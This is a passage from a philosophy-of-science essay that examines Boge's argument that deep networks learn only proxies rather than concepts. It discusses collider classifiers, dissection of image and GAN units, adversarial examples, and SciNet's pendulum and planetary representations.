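Boge considers this a stretch. Changes to an image that people can hardly see may reverse a classifier's answer, and he compares this to a police officer who lets a wanted criminal through a checkpoint because of a little make-up. We would sooner suspect that something was wrong with the officer than that he had alien concepts. The comparison is persuasive for networks that are easy to fool in this way, but Chang and colleagues did not try to fool theirs.

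### Training on a single objective

Boge also has a general reason to expect missing links. Concepts are plastic, in that people can keep enriching them with new connections. A network's design limits how many connections a unit can have, but Boge treats this as a minor limit because a brain also has a finite number of neurons. He thinks it matters more that training minimises a single loss function chosen in advance. The loss may have several terms, such as one for errors and one that penalises large weights, but training still minimises only their total. A person, by contrast, can practise arithmetic and later take up the guitar. Boge concludes that ordinary training is arguably insufficient for the plasticity that makes concepts useful in a changing environment.

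But a network trained on a single objective can learn more than one thing. The scene classifier had one loss function and still developed units for airplanes that served more than one label. Freiesleben also points to transfer learning, in which developers take a network trained on one task and continue its training on another. This often works well with little new data, so the network cannot have learned only peculiarities of the first data set. Here too, learning one skill makes the next easier to acquire.

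Boge could answer that a feature can be useful in many tasks without being linked to anything. A texture detector might help to classify sweaters, carpets and animals even if the network had no representation of wool that it could connect with warmth or sheep. So a network can transfer what it has learned to new tasks without having the plasticity he has in mind. But successful transfer still weakens the inference that a network trained on a single objective lacks links between concepts. Networks differ in how much they can add to what they have learned, and researchers can find out by training them further.

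### How many links are enough?

The requirement of links is controversial. Boge writes that existing theories distinguish concepts partly by their connections to other meaningful representations, but one of the best-known theories does not. In *Concepts* (1998), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that a concept gets its content from a lawful connection to the property it is about. Roughly, the concept dog is about dogs because dogs reliably trigger it. A person's other beliefs about dogs make no difference to this content. Philosophers call this view atomism, because it implies that having one concept does not require having any particular others. Atomism explains how a toddler and a vet can both think about dogs despite having very different beliefs about them. For an atomist, a hidden unit with the right lawful connection to mass might be about mass even if the network had no representation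 of decay.

Boge could reply in two ways. First, Fodor also held that concepts are parts of thoughts and combine to form new ones. Even an atomist can therefore complain that the collider network shows no sign of combining mass with anything else, since it turns each event into a single score. Second, Boge could question the lawful connection, because nobody has shown that anything in the network follows mass itself rather than closeness to the peak or a mixture of mass and some artefact. So an atomist should care more about what the network responds to than about its missing links.

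Those who accept the requirement may still wonder why mass needs links to particle, scatter and decay in particular. Newen and Bartels require much less. On their account, the parrot Alex can have the concept red without knowing anything about light or pigments. By this standard, a minimal net for mass could consist of heavy, light and two contrasting properties of another kind. In the case of the left-handed Z′, the difference in rapidities is a candidate for the other kind. A classifier could use it along with the mass, and at any given mass either the electron or the positron may be nearer to the beam.

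But Alex can report either the colour or the shape of the same object, depending on the question. The classifier merges everything into one score, so nobody can ask it about the mass alone. It fails Newen and Bartels's test for this reason, whether or not it has links to decay. Boge could add that mass, unlike red, is a theoretical concept. People cannot see the mass of a Z′, and they learn what mass is by learning how it relates to energy, momentum and particles.

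To see how many of these relations a student has to learn, imagine one who can use the formula for invariant mass and knows that events near a certain value count as signal, but has never heard that particles decay. She does roughly what the classifier does. If she has the concept of mass, the links to decay are not necessary for it. If she has only a proxy, then most people have only proxies for most scientific concepts, and the difference between people and networks becomes a matter of degree. Freiesleben accepts that learning a concept comes in degrees. For example, a child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones has partly learned addition. Boge's definition of a proxy is all or nothing, since one failure outside the chosen set of tasks is enough to make something a proxy.

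Boge's best answer would draw on Singer's example of the epigenetics class, in which Singer credits even the beginner with a sparse concept that will grow. So it matters whether she can gain links, not how many she has. The physics student can learn that the particle decayed and the next day use this to interpret a kind of collision she has never seen. If the classifier could do something similar after a little more training, Boge would have less reason to treat it differently. He already allows that some organisms, perhaps plants, and not only machines, may have proxies but no concepts.

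### Artefacts of simulated data

To simulate a particle that nobody has found, physicists must assume a mass for it, as Baldi and colleagues did for their heavy Higgs bosons. Boge cites Gregor Kasieczka and David Shih (2020) on the danger that a classifier learns a correlation with the assumed mass and then misses a particle with a different mass. One remedy is to add to the loss a penalty that grows with the correlation between the classifier's output and the mass.

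A classifier with this problem has a narrow skill, but it has not connected mass with a meaningless pattern, because the assumed mass means something to the physicists who chose it. Boge needs a closer counterpart to the smudges he discusses for an image generator, so he asks the reader to imagine subtler artefacts that correlate with the differences between signal and background but correspond to nothing meaningful.

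This is plausible, because simulations of collisions are complicated and artefacts can enter at many points. The W-jet classifier whose score changed in a step is a similar case, since the step probably came from how the simulated data were prepared. But that was a different network, and its threshold can be described in terms physicists understand.

Finding a meaningless link in the Z′ classifier would not rule out meaningful ones. In Boge's example, random flashes of light do not enrich a student's concept of epigenetics, but they do not destroy it either. Some people with synaesthesia see colours when they read numerals and can still count. Boge could reply that a person can tell the flashes apart from epigenetics, while a classifier treats everything that lowers its loss alike. Researchers could test this by constructing events with the mass of the signal and an artefact typical of the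 background. If the artefact often outweighed the mass in the classification, that would be much better evidence for Boge's view than the mere presence of a meaningless link.

### Correlations, numbers and meaning

Numbers are only the medium in which a network works, though the phrase "statistical correlations among numbers" makes its achievement sound unimpressive, partly because numbers seem to be the opposite of meanings. Neuroscientists can also describe a brain without mentioning meaning, by recording how often and when its neurons fire. As *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) points out, these properties are largely independent of the voltages, ions and chemical transmitters involved, so other physical systems could have them too. In principle, someone could accurately describe a physicist at work entirely in terms of firing rates and the correlations among them, and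 she would still have the concept of mass.

Boge is aware of this kind of mistake. He notes that a human body is, biochemically, just a very complex molecule, but that its brain has abilities simpler molecules lack. His contrast between correlations and concepts still holds if it is about explanation. Without mentioning what the physicist's representations mean, it is hard to explain how she uses the same quantity to sort collisions, rule out a decay and plan a new search. The classifier has only sorted collisions, and correlations seem to be enough to explain that.

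He also argues that a representation with content specifies a way the world could be, whereas a network's patterns only have to satisfy the condition that training ended near a minimum of the loss. This argument is less convincing. Suppose a hidden unit tracks a particle's mass, and a badly measured electron causes it to take the value for 950 GeV when the mass was 900 GeV. In a straightforward sense, the unit is wrong about this event, even though training ended where it should have. The dispute is partly about whether this is a mistake by the network or only a mismatch that physicists can notice.

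The word "correlations" can mislead as well, because it suggests something superficial. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, argue that image classifiers succeed by finding complex correlations that are a real feature of the world. An ordinary correlation holds between two quantities. A higher-order correlation involves three or more, and it can exist where no two of them are correlated. Take three numbers that can each be +1 or −1, and suppose that in the signal these four combinations are equally common:

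$$(+1,+1,+1),\quad (+1,-1,-1),\quad (-1,+1,-1),\quad (-1,-1,+1).$$

Each number is +1 half the time, and any two of them agree half the time, as with tossed coins. But the product of all three is always +1. If all eight combinations are equally common in the background, the product there is +1 only half the time. Looking at the numbers one or two at a time therefore can't separate the two classes, but multiplying all three helps.

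Batterman and Woodward illustrate the point with 28-by-28-pixel black-and-white images of handwritten digits. For each digit, they report how often two pixels a fixed distance apart are both white, and how often three pixels in a fixed arrangement are all white. The three-pixel statistics distinguish the digits much better, for example sevens from fours. They also discuss experiments suggesting that networks learn averages and pairwise correlations early in training and higher-order correlations later.

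Invariant mass is a relationship of this kind, since it depends on two energies and an angle together. Only the mass separates signal from background for the vector Z′, so a network that learned correlations there has also found a substitute for mass. Boge can accept this, because he says that a proxy may be nothing more than a pattern of values. But it makes correlations less of a rival explanation than they seemed. We can predict very little from the claim that the network learned correlations until we specify which ones, and for the vector Z′ we have to mention mass or something very like it to do so.

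Batterman and Woodward take no position on whether networks understand anything, and their evidence comes from images, where nearby pixels tend to be similar. They note that methods based on decision trees often do better than deep networks on tables of data. The collider data were tables of momenta and angles, so the argument may not apply to them. In the simulated Higgs search, though, the deep network did much better on such a table than the boosted decision tree did.

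### What one may say about such a network

If the argument is sound, we can't literally say that the collider network has the concept of mass, or anything that presupposes it, such as that the network worked out that a heavy particle had decayed. Where experiments support it, we can still say that the network's activations contain information about mass, or that something in it plays the role of mass in sorting these events. Boge himself attributes the network's success to a proxy for mass. Writers who find this cumbersome can speak of concepts for convenience, as Boge and de Regt do, as long as they tell the reader.

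The argument's premises about missing links and meaningless patterns concern particular networks with a particular kind of training, and they need a new defense for each new case. The argument therefore does not show that deep networks in general cannot have concepts. It is also a poor basis for saying that a network learned "only" correlations, if "only" implies that the network missed the physics.

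The argument also implies that a classifier with only a proxy for mass should fail in certain ways. It should do badly when the hypothetical particle has a different mass or decays into three particles instead of two, and its earlier training should help it little in learning the new task. It should do worse on real collisions wherever the simulation contains artefacts that real data lack. Its output should change when physicists alter an artefact without changing the physics. A classifier that avoided all these failures might still lack the concept of mass, but Boge would then need a separate set of correlations to explain each success, and a single reusable representation of mass would begin to look like the better explanation.

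## An image generator with units for smudges

Boge's main evidence that networks tie apparent concepts to meaningless patterns comes from a network that makes pictures. Some of its hidden units produce trees or doors, while others produce smudges. Researchers found these units by adapting a method for studying networks that classify pictures.

### Matching units to objects

The filters of a convolutional network cover the whole picture, so each hidden unit has a grid of activations, which researchers call an activation map. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, asked whether the places where a unit is most active are also the places where people see some particular thing. (This is the study whose airplane units and low overlaps Freiesleben criticised.)

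They assembled pictures with labels for more than a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to objects and their parts. For most concepts, the labels specify exactly which pixels belong to it, and those pixels form the concept's annotation mask. For each unit, Bau and colleagues then set a threshold so high that its activation exceeds it at only half a per cent of all positions in all pictures. They enlarged the activation map to the size of the picture and kept the positions above the threshold. The score compares this region, $M$, with the mask, $L$:

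$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}.$$

The sums run over all the pictures, and the vertical bars mean the number of pixels. The score is called intersection over union because it divides the number of pixels that are in both regions by the number that are in at least one.

Take two pictures of 100 pixels each. In the first, a dog covers 20 pixels and the unit is highly active on 10, of which 6 lie on the dog. The intersection is 6 and the union is 10 + 20 − 6 = 24. In the second, a dog covers 10 pixels and the unit is not highly active anywhere, so the intersection is 0 and the union is 10. The score for both pictures together is (6 + 0)/(24 + 10) = 6/34, or about 0.18. That is well above the study's cut-off of 0.04, so the unit would count as a dog detector even though it missed one dog completely.

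That cut-off is very low, partly because of how the score is calculated. If a concept covers a tenth of all pixels and a unit is highly active on half a per cent of them, the score cannot exceed 0.05, even if every one of those active pixels lies on the concept. A low score may therefore mean that the unit responds to something other than the concept, or only to the clearest parts of it.

Bau and colleagues therefore also asked people to judge the automatic labels. In the last filter layer of one scene classifier, raters agreed on what activated 194 of the 256 units. For these units, they accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels, compared with 91 per cent of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37 per cent of the automatic labels.

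Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units are special. They replaced the activations of the 256 units with random mixtures of them, using a rotation that the next layer could undo exactly. The output would be the same for every picture, but the number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80 per cent. So the matches depend on which combinations of activations one examines. But the rotated network classifies just as well, so it doesn't need single units that match concepts.

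### Removing trees and smudges

A match between a unit and trees does not show that the unit has any effect. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) tested whether such units do have effects in generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN has two networks, a generator that turns a list of random numbers into a picture and a discriminator that receives photographs and generated pictures. The discriminator is trained to tell the two apart, and the generator is trained to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as photographs. After training, each new list of random numbers yields a new picture.

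Each generator in the study produced one kind of scene, such as churches, kitchens or bedrooms. Bau and colleagues point out that if a picture has a tree in it, a layer's activations must contain that information, because the later layers compute the picture only from those activations. They wanted to know whether some units represent trees separately from the rest, and whether those units cause trees to appear.

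A second network marked the objects in the generated pictures, so the team could calculate overlaps as before. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with a score of 0.34. The tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint, and the researchers could see nothing that the matching regions had in common except that they showed tables.

They then set a group of units to zero, forced the same units to a high value, and measured the difference in the number of tree pixels. Because objects usually depended on several units, they searched for the group with the largest effect. As they set more tree units to zero in the church generator, more of the trees disappeared and the buildings stayed. In conference rooms, setting 20 of 512 units to zero removed most of the people, curtains or windows. Tables and chairs became smaller or fewer but rarely disappeared.

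Adding objects gave a more surprising result. The team forced 20 door units on at a single place in a church scene. On a building, this often produced a door whose size, alignment and colour suited the building, especially where there was already a window. In the sky or on a tree, the same change produced no door, because later layers suppressed the change's effect.

The team found the smudges while looking for the causes of bad pictures. For each of the 512 units in one layer, they looked at the ten pictures, out of 1,000, in which it was most active. In about ten minutes, they flagged 20 units whose pictures had obvious flaws. They then set those units to zero.

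| Pictures | Distance from photographs | Raters who found them more realistic than the originals |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.16 | – |
| 20 flagged units ablated | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units ablated | 43.17 | 49.9% |

The distance is the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of an image classifier's activations for photographs and for generated pictures, and a lower value is better. A shorter account of the work, *On the Units of GANs* (2019), gives different figures for this test (a fall from 52.87 to 32.11 and a preference of 79.0 per cent), but the effect is similar. The distances come from pictures chosen because they strongly activated the flagged units, so they measure how much the repair helps bad pictures, not typical ones.

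### From smudges to beds

Boge accepts that the tree units play the causal role of a concept when the task is to draw trees. He compares ablating them with Alzheimer's disease, in which patients lose particular concepts. The comparison also suggests what is missing, because a patient who has lost a concept tends to fail with it in naming, sorting and defining alike, whereas the generator only draws. Ablation can therefore show a loss only in drawing.

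His doubts about concepts start from the flaws, which he describes as vertical bars and greyish-violet smudges. A person would never learn a semantic connection between beds and such smudges, but he argues that the generator treats both as typical of bedrooms. Faint smudges, hidden under other patterns, may accompany beds in the training photographs. But if smudges are as meaningful to the network as beds, he doubts that anything is meaningful to it. Any semantic net we attributed to it would have a smudge where an object should be. It is simpler to say that the generator learned which pixels occur together.

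Boge thinks it would stretch the word "concept" too far to reply that the generator has learned the concept of a greyish-violet smudge as well as that of a bed, because correlations between pixels explain the smudges equally well.

The weak point is the suggestion that the smudges reflect something in the photographs. If they did, removing them should have made the pictures less like photographs, but it made them more like photographs. Training also works against visible smudges, since they would help the discriminator spot a fake. The smudges seem more likely to be a failure to learn what bedrooms look like than part of what the generator learned. Boge might still be right that the photographs contain a faint pattern, which the generator exaggerates and the distance measure misses, but someone would have to look for it.

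Boge could have used a better example from the same paper. In a living-room generator, one unit consistently responded to white stripes at the top and bottom of the picture, which are letterboxing and presumably came from the training pictures. Anyone who learned about living rooms from those pictures would realise that the stripes are part of the picture and not the room. The generator's training didn't require it to make this distinction, because leaving out the stripes and leaving out the sofa are both failures to match the data. The stripes aren't strictly meaningless, since people have a word for them, but they do support his suspicion that the generator learned about pictures of rooms rather than about rooms.

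Even a learned smudge need not be semantically linked to anything. A printer with a dirty roller leaves a streak on every page, but the streak is not evidence of how the words on the page are related. To show a link, researchers would have to show that one representation affects the other, for instance by forcing the smudge units on and checking whether beds appear or change. Bau and colleagues did not try this. They did find that ablating the flagged units left the flawless parts of the pictures unchanged, which suggests that the network does not need the smudge units to produce beds.

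That finding doesn't show that the generator has a concept of beds, either. Two unrelated pixel patterns could be separated just as cleanly. The result for doors is more relevant, because the effect of one group of units depended on what the rest of the network was drawing. This looks like a link between door and building, both of which people recognise.

It is unclear how strongly this link supports the claim that the generator has concepts. Photographs of churches show doors in walls and not in the sky, so a learned correlation would have the same effect. And for Camp, having concepts means being able to recombine them. Someone who has the concepts of door and sky can imagine a door in the sky. The generator could not produce one even when the researchers forced the door units on, so the strongest evidence that its representations are connected is also evidence that it cannot combine them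 freely.

Boge also points out that the team repaired the generator by switching part of it off, not by teaching it to do better. This matters for his requirement that concepts be revisable. Still, further training does seem to help. Bau and colleagues tracked a bedroom generator during training and found that more and more units came to match objects. Across three versions of the method, the better generators also had more such units. We would expect both results if the flaws reflected incomplete learning, although the researchers did not count the flawed units at each stage.

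### The panda and the gibbon

The other source of evidence is adversarial images, which Boge considers more direct but perhaps weaker. In the best-known example, the classifier GoogLeNet recognises a photograph of a panda with fair confidence. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues added a faint pattern that looks like random noise. The photograph still looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labels it a gibbon with even higher confidence.

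The pattern only looks random. Where training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, an attacker leaves them alone and shifts each pixel value slightly in the direction that raises it:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the size of the shift, and the rest of the term gives its direction for each pixel value.

Tiny changes to many pixel values can add up to a large effect. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of 150,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing one value by 0.01 changes the score by only 0.0001. But if an attacker raises every value with a positive weight and lowers every value with a negative weight, the score rises by 15. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by about 0.04. When the input changes only slightly, deep networks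 often behave enough like weighted sums for the attack to work.

Boge takes the panda example to suggest that, for GoogLeNet, "panda" and "gibbon" are just decisive pixel patterns that correlate imperfectly with the animals. He adds that training a classifier on one kind of adversarial image leaves it vulnerable to others, such as images with simulated snow or fog. Heavier snow hides more of the object but does not always make a mistake more likely, so the changes that disrupt the network's classifications differ from those that disrupt a person's.

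He also relies on *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019). In adversarial training, the program finds the most damaging small change it can make to each training image, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error it causes. This worked well on a standard set of handwritten digits, where the best attack known at the time reduced accuracy only from about 98 to 88 per cent. On small colour photographs, a simple attack reduced it from 87 to below 50 per cent.

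Zhang and colleagues found that the defence gets weaker as an image gets further from the training images. They measured this distance by comparing activations, so it reflects how unusual the image is for a network. An image in a blind spot is far from every training image, but people still recognise it and the network still classifies it correctly. To make such images from the handwritten digits, the team slightly changed the contrast or added a grey background:

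$$x' = \alpha x + \beta, \qquad \alpha \approx 1,\ \beta \approx 0.$$

Accuracy hardly fell. But when the researchers ran an ordinary attack on the altered digits, they easily found small changes that fooled the network. They estimate that about half the test images in the set of colour photographs are already in blind spots.

Boge treats these two steps as one when he writes that small shifts and rescalings are enough to create adversarial examples. This affects his analogy, in which Alex the parrot recognises a yellow ellipse as round but fails when it gets a little longer and a darker yellow. Boge says we would then conclude that Alex had only grouped similar stimuli and had no concept of roundness. But darkening the digits didn't make the networks fail. They failed only after someone used their weights to work out which pixels to change. Nobody can do this to a parrot or a person, so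 we don't know how well either would withstand it.

### Fragile features that work

To argue against attributing alien concepts to networks, Boge gives the example of a police officer who lets a criminal through because of a little make-up. The argument assumes that a network so easily fooled must be malfunctioning. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) give a reason to doubt this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*.

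They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0.$$

It is robust if it remains useful when an attacker makes the worst permitted change $\delta$ to every image:

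$$\mathbb{E}\big[\inf_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

Suppose dogs have the label +1 and cats −1, and a certain fine texture has an average value of 0.2 for dogs and −0.2 for cats, so it helps tell them apart. If an invisible change to the image can move that value by 0.5 in either direction, the average for dogs can fall to 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, which indicates a cat. A feature that starts at 0.8 for dogs would fall only to 0.3 and still indicate a dog. Ordinary training uses both features because both lower the loss, which doesn't depend on whether a feature would still indicate the right animal after such a change.

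To find out whether such fragile features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to a person. They took each photograph, say of a dog, picked another class at random, say cat, and changed the photograph invisibly until a standard classifier called it a cat. Then they labelled it "cat". A new network trained only on these images still classified unaltered photographs with good accuracy. It could not have learned this from the ears and tails, which no longer matched the labels. The fragile features must therefore occur in ordinary photographs too and indicate what is in them.

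Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that this accounts for every adversarial image. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed some that don't exploit such features.

The experiment supports Boge in one respect, because a network that recognises dogs partly by an invisible texture does not rely only on what people mean by "dog". But the experiment undermines the comparison with the police officer. A better comparison would be a sniffer dog that misses a suspect because someone has masked his scent. Bystanders notice no difference, but they would be mistaken to conclude that something is wrong with the dog, because it was using real information that they cannot perceive.

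Boge recognises that these features may be hidden patterns that are useful rather than misleading, and this possibility gives rise to his Actually Smart Hans Problem. He can also insist that a useful texture is not yet a concept. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether features generalise to new photographs, not whether a network can combine them or use them for anything besides classification. But then his argument depends on the absence of links between concepts, and the panda adds little to it, because a network could be easy or hard to fool whether or not it has such links.

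People can see some of what misleads a network. In an experiment by Zhou and Firestone, participants looked at adversarial images and guessed which label a computer had given each one. Buckner reports in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) that they did well above chance for most of the images. Buckner has also argued that the limited choice of labels makes networks look worse than they are, since they cannot answer that an image resembles one thing in some ways and another in others. Boge replies that the experiment covered only a selection of adversarial images, in which human and machine recognition still partly agree. That seems right, and guessing a label from a short list shows at most that people can see some resemblance, not that the network had a concept.

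More usefully, Buckner divides the features that people cannot make sense of into artefacts and patterns in the data that only non-human processing can detect. Even an artefact need not be meaningless. The red eyes in a flash photograph, for example, are false in one sense, because nobody's eyes are that colour. But they are a reliable sign of a face and a flash, and someone who knows how flash photography works can learn something from them. Whether a smudge or a texture is meaningless depends on what produces it, and researchers mostly have not found that out in the cases Boge discusses.

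The cause of adversarial weakness itself was still in dispute in 2025. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes it to superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units by letting them share. Räz mentions a sign of this, single units that respond to unrelated things such as cats and cars. Sharing can cause interference. Suppose a network has only two units for three features, and represents them by the directions

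$$A = (1,\,0),\quad B = \big(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big),\quad C = \big(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big).$$

Adding $B$ and $C$ gives $(-1, 0)$, the exact opposite of $A$. An attacker can therefore cancel the network's evidence for $A$ by adding a little of $B$ and $C$ to an image, without changing anything in the image related to $A$. If this is what happens to the panda, GoogLeNet might have a good representation of pandas that other features can cancel. The mistake would then result from crowding among the features, and we would learn very little from it about whether the representation has content.

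## SciNet and the constants of a pendulum

Nobody identified what the hidden units of the collider networks computed, but researchers did identify what some hidden units computed in Boge's other physics example, a network called SciNet. Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*. They made its middle layer so narrow that they could plot every unit in it. When they trained SciNet on data from a swinging pendulum, two of these units came to track the two constants in the pendulum's equation of motion, although neither constant was among the network's inputs.

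### A narrow layer and a question

SciNet follows a simple picture of how physicists work. A physicist watches a particle for a few seconds and writes down its speed and starting position. If someone then asks where the particle will be a minute later, she can answer from those two numbers without going back to her observations.

In SciNet, a network called the encoder, $E$, turns the observations $o$ into a few activations $r$, which form the middle layer. A second network, the decoder $D$, receives these activations and a question $q$, and returns an answer $\hat a$:

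$$r = E(o), \qquad \hat a = D(r, q).$$

Each training example consists of observations, a question and the correct answer $a$. SciNet resembles an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input through a narrow layer and is trained to reproduce it, but SciNet only has to keep the information needed to answer the questions.

A narrow layer doesn't guarantee that anyone can read it. A network that needs two numbers could just as well store their sum and their difference, for example. Iten and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the loss. For each middle unit $i$, the encoder computes a mean $\mu_i$ and a spread $\sigma_i$, and the program draws the activation at random from a normal distribution with that mean and spread. Apart from a constant, the loss is

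$$(\hat a - a)^2 + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_i \big(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - \ln \sigma_i^2\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and was 0.001 for the pendulum.

The term in brackets is smallest, at 1, when $\mu_i = 0$ and $\sigma_i = 1$. A unit that always has these values produces only noise and carries no information. To carry information, its mean has to vary with the observations by more than the spread, which increases the penalty. With $\mu_i = 1$ and $\sigma_i = 0.1$, the term is about 5.6. So training leaves a unit idle unless using it improves the answers enough to outweigh the penalty. Iten and colleagues also show that the average penalty sets an upper limit on how statistically dependent the units can be, so keeping it low limits how much they duplicate each other.

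### The damped pendulum

The equation of motion is

$$m\ddot{x} = -\kappa x - b\dot{x}.$$

Here $x$ is the displacement, $\dot x$ the velocity, $\ddot x$ the acceleration and $m$ the mass. The spring constant $\kappa$ measures how strongly the pendulum is pulled back to the centre, and the damping factor $b$ measures how strongly its motion is resisted. (Strictly, this describes a weight on a spring, but a pendulum making small swings obeys an equation of the same form.) If the damping is weak, the solution is

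$$x(t) = A_0\, e^{-bt/2m}\cos(\omega t + \delta_0), \qquad \omega = \sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{m} - \frac{b^2}{4m^2}}.$$

The exponential makes the swings shrink, and $\omega$ sets how fast they follow one another.

Iten and colleagues simulated pendulums with a mass of 1 kg that all started 1 metre from the centre. They varied $\kappa$ between 5 and 10 kg/s² and $b$ between 0.5 and 1 kg/s. The encoder received 50 positions from the first five seconds. The question was a time between zero and ten seconds, and the decoder had to return the pendulum's position at that time. The middle layer had three units, one more than the problem needs.

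After training on 95,000 examples, SciNet typically erred on new ones by less than 2 per cent of the starting amplitude, or 2 centimetres. This standard is less demanding at late times, because after ten seconds the swings have shrunk to about 8 centimetres with the weakest damping and to less than 1 centimetre with the strongest.

One unit varied almost linearly with $b$ and hardly depended on $\kappa$. Another varied almost linearly with $\kappa$ and did not depend on $b$. The third stayed nearly constant. The order of the units is arbitrary, and *SciNet PyTorch*, an independent reconstruction of this example, produced a different one.

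In another example, a free particle hits a second particle that is rotating on a rod. SciNet had to predict the rotating particle's later position from the motion before the collision and the free particle's path afterwards. Its single middle unit came to track the total angular momentum, which the collision leaves unchanged. The error was below 4 per cent even though Iten and colleagues had added random noise to the positions.

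### From Earth's view to the Sun's

The constants of a pendulum don't change during a swing, but the positions of planets do. For the planetary example, Iten and colleagues therefore added a step that moves the middle layer forward one week at a time:

$$r(t_{i+1}) = r(t_i) + c.$$

Training could choose the constant $c$, but the step could only add it. SciNet received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth on one date and had to predict them for up to 50 weeks. The data were 3,665 simulated weekly observations covering the lifetime of Copernicus, with Earth and Mars on circular orbits. The typical error was below 0.4 per cent of a full circle, or about a degree and a half.

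The two middle units tracked mixtures of the heliocentric angles, the directions of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun. The restriction on the weekly step largely explains why. Earth's angle advances by about 6.9 degrees a week and Mars's by about 3.7, so a fixed weekly step can describe both. It can't describe the direction of Mars as seen from Earth, because Mars usually drifts one way against the stars but reverses for some weeks when Earth overtakes it. The sum and the difference of the heliocentric angles also advance by a fixed amount each week, so the restriction doesn't favour the angles themselves over mixtures of them.

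SciNet found convenient coordinates, which Copernicus also needed, but they do not settle which body is at rest. The same two angles describe the system of the sixteenth-century astronomer Tycho Brahe equally well. In his system, the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a stationary Earth, and an observer on Earth would see the Sun and Mars in the same directions as in Copernicus's system. Krenn therefore goes too far in *Physics Insights from Neural Networks* by describing the result as a switch to a heliocentric worldview.

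### What the match shows

The pendulum result is better evidence that a network uses the information it encodes than a successful probe on a jet classifier. A probe may find information that later layers ignore, but SciNet's decoder receives information about the observations only through the middle layer. Since one of the three units barely varies, the other two must carry what the decoder needs. Iten and colleagues did not report setting the damping unit to zero, but it is hard to see how the decoder could distinguish pendulums that settle quickly from those that settle slowly if they did.

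It is less clear which concept the other active unit corresponds to. Iten and colleagues describe it in one place as storing the frequency and in another as storing the spring constant $\kappa$. With a mass of 1 kg and weak damping, the frequency is close to $\sqrt{\kappa}$, and for $\kappa$ between 5 and 10, $\sqrt{\kappa}$ departs from a straight line by only about 4 per cent of its range. A unit that tracked the frequency would therefore look much like one that tracked the spring constant.

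A physicist can tell frequency from stiffness because hanging a heavier weight on the same spring lowers the frequency but does not change the stiffness. SciNet could not tell them apart because every pendulum had the same mass. Doubling the mass, the spring constant and the damping factor together would leave the pendulum's motion unchanged, so the unit would take the same value even though the spring was twice as stiff.

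The design also favoured variables that physicists would recognise, because Iten and colleagues varied $\kappa$ and $b$ independently and the penalty encourages independent units. They note that their results assume uncorrelated sampling. In a follow-up partly by the same researchers, *Operationally meaningful representations of physical systems in neural networks*, Poulsen Nautrup, Metger and colleagues (2020) warn that favouring independent variables can reproduce biases in how people collected the data. If stiffer springs in the simulation had usually come with heavier damping, the penalty would have favoured a different pair of variables.

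For this reason, SciNet gives little support to a step in Boge's argument about the collider network. Boge supposes that researchers could, with some extra effort, have found units for mass in that network, as they did for damping in SciNet. But the collider network had layers of 50 units and was not designed to keep separate quantities in separate units, so its substitute for mass may well be spread over many of them.

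### Nothing to link to

Boge's verdict that the networks learned "statistical correlations among numbers" covers SciNet too. He attributes its success to proxies for the damping and spring constants. In the collider case he had to infer that the links to other concepts were missing, but SciNet's design makes their absence almost certain. The middle layer has two active units, the decoder answers one kind of question, and nothing connects the damping unit to friction, energy or any other system.

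An electrical circuit illustrates the lack of links. In a suitable circuit, the charge on a capacitor follows the same equation as the pendulum, with electrical resistance in the role of damping. Given the right values, SciNet would predict the charge without retraining, because it would receive the same numbers. A physicist who made the same prediction would know that friction and resistance are different things that play the same role in the equation. SciNet could not distinguish the two, so by Boge's standard it has no concept of damping.

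But the task gave training no reason to produce such links. Take energy, which for the pendulum is

$$\mathcal{E} = \tfrac12 m\dot x^2 + \tfrac12 \kappa x^2, \qquad \frac{d\mathcal{E}}{dt} = -b\,\dot x^2.$$

The second equation follows from the first and the equation of motion, and it shows that the damping factor also determines how fast the pendulum loses energy. A student who learns this has enriched her concept of damping. SciNet was given no questions about energy, so the lack of an answer is no evidence about whether a network of this kind could learn the connection. The missing links support Boge's verdict on this trained network but give no reason to extend it to deep networks in general.

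The pendulum result doesn't support Boge's other premise, that we should expect links to meaningless patterns. The network's spare unit could have picked up such a pattern, but it stayed nearly unused. This is weak evidence against the premise, because the pendulum data were clean simulations with few meaningless patterns to pick up.

Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues moved towards richer tasks by attaching several decoders to one encoder. Each decoder answers its own questions, and training penalises the encoder for sending it more numbers than it needs. They explain the idea with a particle's mass $m$ and charge $q$. A network could store $m+q$ and $m-q$ without losing information, but answering a question about mass alone would then require both numbers. They consider mass and charge the better variables because some real questions depend on only one of them. In one example, decoders had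 to predict how charged particles move, with or without other charged particles nearby. The network separated the quantities that matter for a particle on its own from those that affect how particles interact.

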